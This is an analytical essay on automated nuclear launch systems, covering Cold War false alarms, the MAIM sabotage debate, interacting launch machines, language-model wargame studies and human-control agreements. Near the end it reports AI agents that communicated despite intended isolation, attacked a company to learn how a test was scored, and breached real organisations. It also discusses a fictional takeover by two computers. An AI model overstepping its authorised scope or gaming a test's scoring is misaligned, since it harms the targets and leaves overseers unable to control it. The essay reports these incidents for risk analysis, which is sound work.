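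Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published some of the instructions. Moscow had told his station to watch how many windows were lit at night in government offices and to check the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. By his account, officers abroad did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported what Moscow had asked for, and Moscow grew more worried as the reports came in.

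A review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, written in 1990 and declassified in 2015, described a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American power. The model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. American power was set at 100, and the model's operators thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 or more. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it had fallen below 40, the operators would have warned the leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also relayed a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked within weeks.

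That claim deserves little weight on its own, since nobody has found an order or a Politburo decision to support it. In nuclear command terms, the model was decision support. But it shows how a computer can make a vague fear look precise. Changing a few of the 40,000 weights might have moved the score by five points. The score also measured long-term decline, which is a motive for preventive attack, while the officers counting windows were looking for signs of an imminent attack. A leader who received both could easily have taken the score as confirmation of the officers' reports.

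The most debated episode came during Able Archer 83, an exercise in November 1983 in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons at the end of an imaginary war. It took place about six weeks after the satellite false alarm that Petrov dismissed. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Germany, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert. The 1990 review praised his decision and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without knowing it.

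Several historians think this goes too far. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles argued from East European archives that officials were still building up RYAN in 1983 and that the Warsaw Pact knew Able Archer was an exercise. Marshal Akhromeev, who had been deputy chief of the General Staff, later told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that he did not remember the exercise. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 also concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war. There is good evidence that some air units went on higher alert, but the evidence that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering a strike is poor, though secrecy about Soviet leadership records makes this hard to rule out.

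At the time of the exercise, the Soviet Union was still testing the command rockets for Perimeter, which entered service fourteen months later. According to the table, a rival is most tempted to strike during this period, before the system is switched on. There is no sign that anyone in Washington proposed using the opportunity or knew it existed.

### Plans against China

American officials seriously studied a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, when China was close to its first nuclear test. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a test ban, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Military staffs and civilian officials considered air strikes, sabotage and a raid by forces from Taiwan. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson document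 this history from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

A 1964 State Department study argued against an attack because a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify one, American intelligence might have missed some sites, and China could rebuild. In September, President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let the test go ahead than make an unprovoked attack. The administration still sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, again without result, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

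The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, so conditions for a preventive attack were nearly ideal. The study's reasons against attacking were that the shift in power was too small and that an attack would not have stopped it for long. These reasons closely match Debs and Monteiro's first condition.

Five years later the Soviet Union seemed to be considering the same thing. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper about a possible attack. Fearing an attack, Chinese leaders left Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. China returned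 to border talks the same month.

Hints like these could help distinguish a plan from an intention, but these ones remain ambiguous. The Soviet Union may have wanted to know whether the United States would interfere because it was about to attack, or it may have asked, and made sure that China heard about it, only to frighten China into negotiating. It did not attack, and it got the talks. China had some nuclear weapons by then but could not have been confident of retaliating against Moscow, so it would have wanted to switch on a dead hand in October 1969 if it had owned one.

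Governments have sometimes carried out such plans. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three target countries had nuclear weapons. No state has tried to disarm a rival that had a secure second-strike capability. Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, but Russia could still have retaliated with its submarines and land-based missiles. This record is only partly reassuring, because these preventive attacks and plans were all aimed at reactors and bomb programmes. No nuclear state has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival whose AI it believed would soon be able to disarm it.

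### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most discussed proposal for that situation comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it does not concern launch systems as such. Nuclear deterrence comes in because a state with superintelligence might find a way round it. The argument has roughly four steps:

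1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every rival, including nuclear-armed ones.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would rather risk a conflict than let it finish.
3. They could find and disrupt its AI project, from cyberattacks on the training of a model up to missile strikes on data centres.
4. Knowing this, the leading state would give up its bid for dominance rather than risk a major war.

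Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, they present it partly as a forecast and partly as advice. They argue that states would probably behave like this anyway, and that governments should make the arrangement safer, for example by announcing in advance how their responses would escalate.

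The second step is Fearon's commitment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think preventive war over AI is more plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use the technology for domination. Delaney considers one remedy, in which the United States would give its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments or letting anyone build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to believe that the rule was in place, and it cannot inspect American AI any more than it can inspect launch software.

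*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls MAIM "preemption" and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the definitions used here it is preventive, since the saboteur does not expect an imminent attack. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence more than the similar name suggests. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate and hopes never to do so, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to prevent the harm.

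### Seeing the project and agreeing on a threshold

Before a rival can decide to sabotage an AI project, it has to find the project and judge what the AI can do. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival would be able to, because leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that developers might spread the work over many sites or conceal it, and that even a rival that could see the buildings might misjudge what the AI inside could do. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developers themselves cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and it can become more capable after its main training is over.

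Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would win access for inspectors. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a violation until it has seen one, and it would not be allowed to inspect without that threat.

Even with good information, the rival would have to decide how much progress was too much. AI research advances by small steps, none as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Critics warn of "salami slicing", in which a state never takes a step large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. This line is blurred too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, because engineers rely so heavily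 on AI to write code.

MIRI also thinks the line comes too late, since fully automated research might lead to a decisive advantage within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years, and that a vague line can still deter. They cite American generals, who have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure might meet a nuclear response. The generals have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has brought down the American power grid. The example supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point, but both sides would notice a blackout. If the line is vague and the project is hidden, a state might cross the line without knowing it, or its rival might wrongly believe it had crossed. The rival might then attack without proof, as Debs and Monteiro describe.

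### What sabotage would achieve

MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers can restart a damaged training run from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises on AI rivalry that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He admits the sample is small. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects its project to bring world domination will probably accept the delay. The saboteur would then have to threaten something besides the project, which would make a wider war more likely.

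Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage may not stop a rival determined to build superintelligence. They think it would still help, because the rival would have to spend money and time on protection, and would reveal its aggressive intentions by refusing inspections and hardening its data centres. The last point is doubtful, because a state that feared sabotage and wanted only security would also harden its data centres, just as states with no plans to attack have hardened their missile silos.

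The main objection for nuclear states is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and American leaders, expecting this, might not believe a Chinese threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can start with low-level cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, and that each step shows they are serious while leaving time to negotiate. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, calls such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They argue that a state seeking total dominance has already committed something close to an act of war, and that its rivals are defending themselves.

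They also argue that the danger comes from the race and would exist without their proposal. This is partly right. Russia has little chance of catching up in AI and, by their account, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's work. But a government that announces it is ready to sabotage a rival may later feel bound to do so, even on poor evidence.

The case for striking first assumes that superintelligence would let one state dominate nuclear-armed rivals. Fearon argues that it would not, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming strike would be enormously complex, nobody could test it realistically, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, isolated computer networks and other ways of delivering warheads. In the same volume, Karl Mueller, a RAND political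 scientist, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack because it wrongly thought that a rival was about to make its missiles useless. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, sees the main danger in the long, uncertain period before the technology arrives. That period resembles the months before an AI in command of nuclear weapons is switched on.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. But they think both might run that risk if an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, were plainly under way. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

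Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 per cent, while raising each by ten would increase it to 39 per cent.

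Nobody in this debate applies MAIM to an automated launch system, and doing so would be conjecture. A launch system would be a harder target in almost every respect than the AI projects MAIM covers. It needs no giant data centre, so a rival could not find it by its heat or electricity use. It would probably sit inside existing NC3, where interference during a crisis could look like the start of a nuclear attack. A rival would do best to sabotage suppliers or test software early, in peacetime, but that is also when it would know least about whether the system was worth the risk.

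Some critics would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks. Submarines and command links that can survive a first strike are the older equivalent for nuclear command.

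## Two automated systems facing each other

A state that could not stop its rival from automating nuclear launch might automate its own, and each system would then monitor the other side's forces for signs of attack. Warning systems already do this, but people interpret the signs. An officer who learns that enemy bomber crews have started their engines can ask whether something has frightened them, whereas an automated launch system would apply the rule its designers gave it.

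A false alarm could then reinforce itself. Suppose A's machine misreads its sensors and puts A's forces on higher alert. B's machine detects this real alert and raises B's alert level. A's machine now has good evidence of activity on B's side, which seems to confirm the false alarm. Only the first step involves a malfunction. People can get into the same spiral, and Operation RYAN reinforced Moscow's fears in a similar way, but people usually take long enough over each step for someone to telephone the other side.

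Suppose that each step up by one side has a probability *q* of leading to a step up by the other, and that the tenth step is a launch. If a false alarm causes the first step, nine more must follow before a launch. If *q* is 0.5, about one such false alarm in 500 ends in a launch. If *q* is 0.9, as it might be in a crisis, 39 per cent do. Those nine steps would take an hour and a half if people spent ten minutes on each, but only a minute and a half if machines spent ten seconds on each.

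Real machines would probably be slower than this. Some writers fear a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Trading programs receive each other's orders directly, but a launch machine could detect a rise in its rival's threat estimate only through the results, such as heavier radio traffic, submarines leaving port or launchers driving out of their garages, some of which take hours. The two systems would react to each other at machine speed only if an alert produced signs that were both quick and visible, or after one side had launched.

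### How the risks add up

Suppose, using an invented figure, that an automated launch system has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching by mistake in any year. The chance of getting through 30 years without a mistaken launch is 0.999 to the power of 30, or about 97 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 3 per cent. With two such systems, operating independently, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 5.8 per cent.

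The second machine also makes each mistake worse. If only A has automated and its machine fires a few missiles in error, B's leaders may wait, see that no more are coming, and decide not to retaliate. If B has automated too, its machine will detect a real attack and retaliate as designed. With both sides automated, the chance of a mistaken launch nearly doubles, and almost every such launch leads to a nuclear exchange.

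Each machine's alerts are data for the other, so facing an automated rival should raise each machine's own rate of error. Treating the two systems as independent ignores this effect. Crises also raise the error rate, because there is more military activity to misread and the owner may have told the machine to act on weaker evidence. A shared cause of error that left each machine's rate unchanged would not increase the total risk. If both machines could fire by mistake only on the same night, the total would stay at 3 per cent.

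| Invented assumptions, over 30 years | One machine | Two machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year throughout | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| As above, but facing another machine doubles the rate | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.1% in 27 calm years, 2% in each of three crisis years | 8.4% | 16.1% |
| As above, but facing another machine doubles the rate | 8.4% | 29.7% |

An owner could switch the machine on only in crises, as the Soviet Union apparently did with Perimeter. In the third row, this would reduce one machine's risk only from 8.4 to 5.9 per cent, because most of the risk comes from the three crisis years.

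A trial run could not show that a machine was as safe as the first row assumes, because engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch order to be 95 per cent confident of it.

### Four false alarms in eight months

The best evidence on how warning systems fail comes from real false alarms. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reconstructs a series of US false alarms from declassified documents. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning network, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same information appeared at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and in the Pentagon's war room. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not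 aboard.

Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that a military aide, William Odom, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and he was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. NORAD officers later told a senator that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. If so, it took a long time for Brzezinski to hear of their doubts.

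The attack on the screens was a simulation that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent to the live warning display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, but the documents do not support such a simple explanation. NORAD's commander conceded that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received the money.

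Three more false alarms followed the next year, a minor one on 28 May and two serious ones in June. On 3 June 1980 a NORAD computer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s in routine messages that gave the number of missiles launched. The messages reported two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. It happened again three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that afternoon, called the information "almost identical" to that of 3 June. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

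Brown expected more false alarms but told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable mistake. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, thought officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if the two countries had been in a crisis.

These incidents also came close to starting a loop in which one side's alert alarms the other. After the first alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had probably learned of it from American newspapers, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had already noticed the alert. After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a "chain reaction". An anonymous official could not rule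 it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

### Petrov, and a machine in his place

The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled on 26 September 1983 was different because it came from the sensors. Soviet satellites indicated that one American missile had been launched, and then four more. Engineers later traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle to the satellites. Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He had been trained to expect an enormous American first strike, so five missiles made no sense. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had also detected nothing, though they could not detect missiles below the horizon and would have missed even a real attack in the first part of its flight.

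What an automated launch system would have done with the same data depends on its launch rule.

| False alarm | Data | Machine that acts on a single warning report | Machine that needs satellites and radars to agree | Machine that waits for nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Up to 2,200 missiles on the screens, nothing on the sensors | Launches | Holds | Holds |
| June 1980 | Messages reporting 2 and then 200 missiles, nothing on the sensors | Probably launches | Holds | Holds |
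| September 1983 | Five missiles on the satellites, nothing on the radars | Launches, unless it ignores small attacks | Holds | Holds |

The 1979 false alarm would be the hardest case for software trained on simulated attacks. The false data came from a simulated attack, so the software would probably have reported a real attack with high confidence.

Designers could give a machine Petrov's first reason as a rule, such as ignoring any attack by fewer than 50 missiles. But a decapitation strike might need only a handful, and fear of decapitation is the usual reason for building the machine. Waiting for radar confirmation is safer, but it uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. By the Soviet figures given earlier, radars would confirm an attack only about 14 minutes before impact. An owner afraid of being too late would therefore lean towards the riskier rules on the left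 of the table.

Petrov's distrust of the satellites would be harder to write down, because it came from knowing how new the system was and what people had said about it. Horowitz worries that a state that completely trusted AI warning might remove its watch officers, or that automation bias might stop the officers from questioning the machine.

### Better sensors

Automation could well have made these incidents less dangerous. In 1979 and 1980 people ended the alarms by checking the screens against the satellites and radars. A computer could make that comparison within seconds, before anyone woke Brzezinski. Tired, angry or badly trained people also cause accidents. Horowitz argues that software that recognised launches faster could give leaders more time, which they might use to reason carefully instead of making a snap judgement.

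Better sensing might help in a crisis but would not be enough on an ordinary day, as some invented figures show. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, 91 per cent of alarms would still be false, because attacks are so rare. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000 each day, half the old system's alarms would be real, compared with 99 per cent of the new system's.

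The better system's alarms are therefore credible in a crisis, provided that the crisis does not also make false alarms more common. If false alarms became a hundred times as common, half of all alarms would again be false. These figures support giving an official better information, but they do not support automated launch, because most of the better system's alarms would still be false in ordinary times.

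Better sensors would make the first mistaken alert less likely, so fewer chains would start. But once one side had gone on alert, the other side's machine would detect it more reliably and be more likely to respond, so *q* in the notation above would be higher.

### RAND's wargame

Automated systems that react to each other might start a crisis well before nuclear weapons were involved. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, expects webs of algorithms to extend across armed forces, intelligence agencies and foreign-policy institutions. RAND ran a wargame of this kind of conflict to explore whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, describes a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against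 it, and all four countries have AI and autonomous weapons.

In a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., RAND, 2020), the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to show resolve, so the level of autonomy itself became a threat. A government that switched on an automated launch system in a crisis would be doing the same with far more at stake. Wong and her colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

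The last point matters for the chain of alerts, because a machine that detected steps up but missed steps down could keep a chain going after its rival had tried to stop. But the game dealt with conventional weapons and was presented as exploratory. People decided what the fictional machines could do, so the game is better evidence of how officials might use autonomous systems than of how the systems would behave.

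### Language models as nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put AI systems directly in charge of both sides in simulated nuclear crises. He used three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

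On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that included alerts and warnings as well as strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

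Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Deaths did not affect who won. The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. A model that followed these instructions had little reason to make concessions.

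Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side usually did what it had announced, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 was just as credible when it played itself, and that game ran for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The difference may be that GPT-5.2 announced restraint and kept to it. Two games with opposite outcomes are weak evidence that credibility is dangerous in itself.

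The results on deadlines may matter more for automated launch. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest actions rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one. A state that judged a rival's automated system by how it behaved in calm years could make the same mistake, since incoming missiles impose a much harder deadline than any in the simulation. Payne warns that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios.

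That game also included an accident. Payne had given each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming a more severe one, and only the side responsible would learn that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war. The models reached all-out war three times in the tournament, twice through accidents of this kind and once because Gemini chose it.

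### A benchmark with a different answer

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), language models looked much more cautious about using nuclear weapons. The study gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Changing the country and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

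Payne's 95 per cent is higher partly because it counts games instead of answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 32 choices per game. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap is probably because the models faced opponents that escalated, under rules that rewarded escalation. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot be the whole explanation.

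The benchmark also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that used such a model could not be sure what it would recommend, and neither could a rival with an exact copy.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. Averaged across the models, threats or use of nuclear weapons made up 31 per cent of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. But if two states automated with the same commercial model, their systems might still behave differently because each would be advising a different country.

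These results are limited because the models had to choose from a list of options. When the researchers repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. The study also had no human comparison group and used only English prompts.

In an earlier study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Discover's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack* quotes one justification for a nuclear strike: "We have it! Let's use it." That response came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow human preferences, so it is a poor guide to the versions people used.

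*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts, 107 of them in the paper's first version, in a game about a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Players recommended rules of engagement to the president but had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario.

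Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and none of the models was built for nuclear command. A state that automated launch would more likely use narrow software that classifies sensor data and does not reason about reputation or bargain with an opponent. The simulations are more relevant to language models that advise leaders in a crisis, and they do not estimate how often two automated launch systems would start a war.

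### Colossus and Guardian

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a connection to it. The two computers develop a shared language that people cannot understand. When the governments cut the connection, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the connection, but too late to stop a missile from destroying a Soviet town. The two computers then merge and take control of the world.

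As a thought experiment, the film is useful because only some of these steps require a machine with aims of its own.

| Step in the film | Does it need a machine with its own aims? |
|---|---|
| Governments automate launch and give up the means of stopping it | No. People might do this out of fear, or to make a threat believable |
| One machine detects the other | No. Ordinary intelligence software might do it |
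| The machines exchange data | Not if engineers connect them. A machine that demanded the connection would need aims |
| They fire when the link goes dead | No. A machine might have a rule that treats lost contact as a sign of attack |
| They use missiles to bargain with their owners | Almost certainly |
| They merge and take control | Yes |

In the film, the machines cooperate against their owners. The false alarms and chains of alerts described above require only two sets of rules that react to each other, without cooperation or aims. Even if a machine like Colossus is impossible, two automated systems could both treat a cut cable as an attack.

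The steps that require an AI to have aims look somewhat less far-fetched after the events of 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a hacking test in July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests.

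These agents worked for one developer at a time, with hacking tools and a task to complete, and none of the reports concerned nuclear systems. But the agents went beyond their authorised scope in pursuit of an ordinary goal, without anything like the ambitions of Colossus. A state could avoid this danger by keeping such agents out of NC3 and using simpler software, though two simple systems could still trigger each other.

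## Agreements to keep humans in control

Rival automated systems could not trigger each other if both states had agreed not to build them. Since 2022 several nuclear states have promised to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises, and none gives another state the right to check whether it is being kept.

### Promises from 2022 to 2026

In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" (quoted in Su and colleagues). Read literally, "informing" covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader before the decision. But no state has fully explained which actions it counts as critical.

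The United States then tried to win wider support for human control of nuclear weapons by including a sentence on it in a draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI. It dropped the sentence from the final version after officials from non-nuclear states objected in private that it might make it seem legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, sixty countries have endorsed the declaration.

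In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* that the official Chinese summary made the same point, but it was unclear whether any talks would follow. The wording is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers the decision but not the information used to make it.

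In 2023 members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill to ban the use of government money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system", but it did not pass. The defence act for 2025 mentions "positive human actions" only in a statement of policy, which carries no penalty. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills, on human responsibility for military AI and on preserving soldiers' skills. Neither had passed by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). A spending ban would mean more to a rival than a presidential statement, because a later president could not drop the ban without Congress.

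In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution (draft A/C.1/80/L.56) on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. It demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over them until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The nine opponents included six nuclear states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mexico proposed the resolution to reduce the risk of accidental detonations and of decisions that no human had authorised, according to SinEmbargo's *La ONU respalda iniciativa de México* (2025).

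The UN's summary does not give the opponents' reasons, and three of those countries had promised human control in 2022. They may have disliked the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or its coverage of whole command systems, including software that the United States already uses. The Assembly passed a more general resolution on military AI the same day, by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed that one too, but Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, so those two probably objected specifically to the nuclear text.

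The NPT review conference of May 2026 ended without consensus, as UA.News noted in *UN Committee Supports Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed text on AI or anything else. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. A few months later, at the review conference of a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states called on the nuclear states to keep their weapons fully under human control, ETV Bharat reported. None of the nine nuclear states attended.

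### The Shenzhen summit

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

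This understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but its requirement is weaker. Lima required human control, whereas this requires only that humans be "involved", which would include an officer who pressed a button whenever a screen prompted him. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent also said that it would not affect the two countries' competition over AI.

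Trump and Xi then met Vladimir Putin for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026) goes through the declaration clause by clause in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, and none of the clauses quoted there mentions AI.

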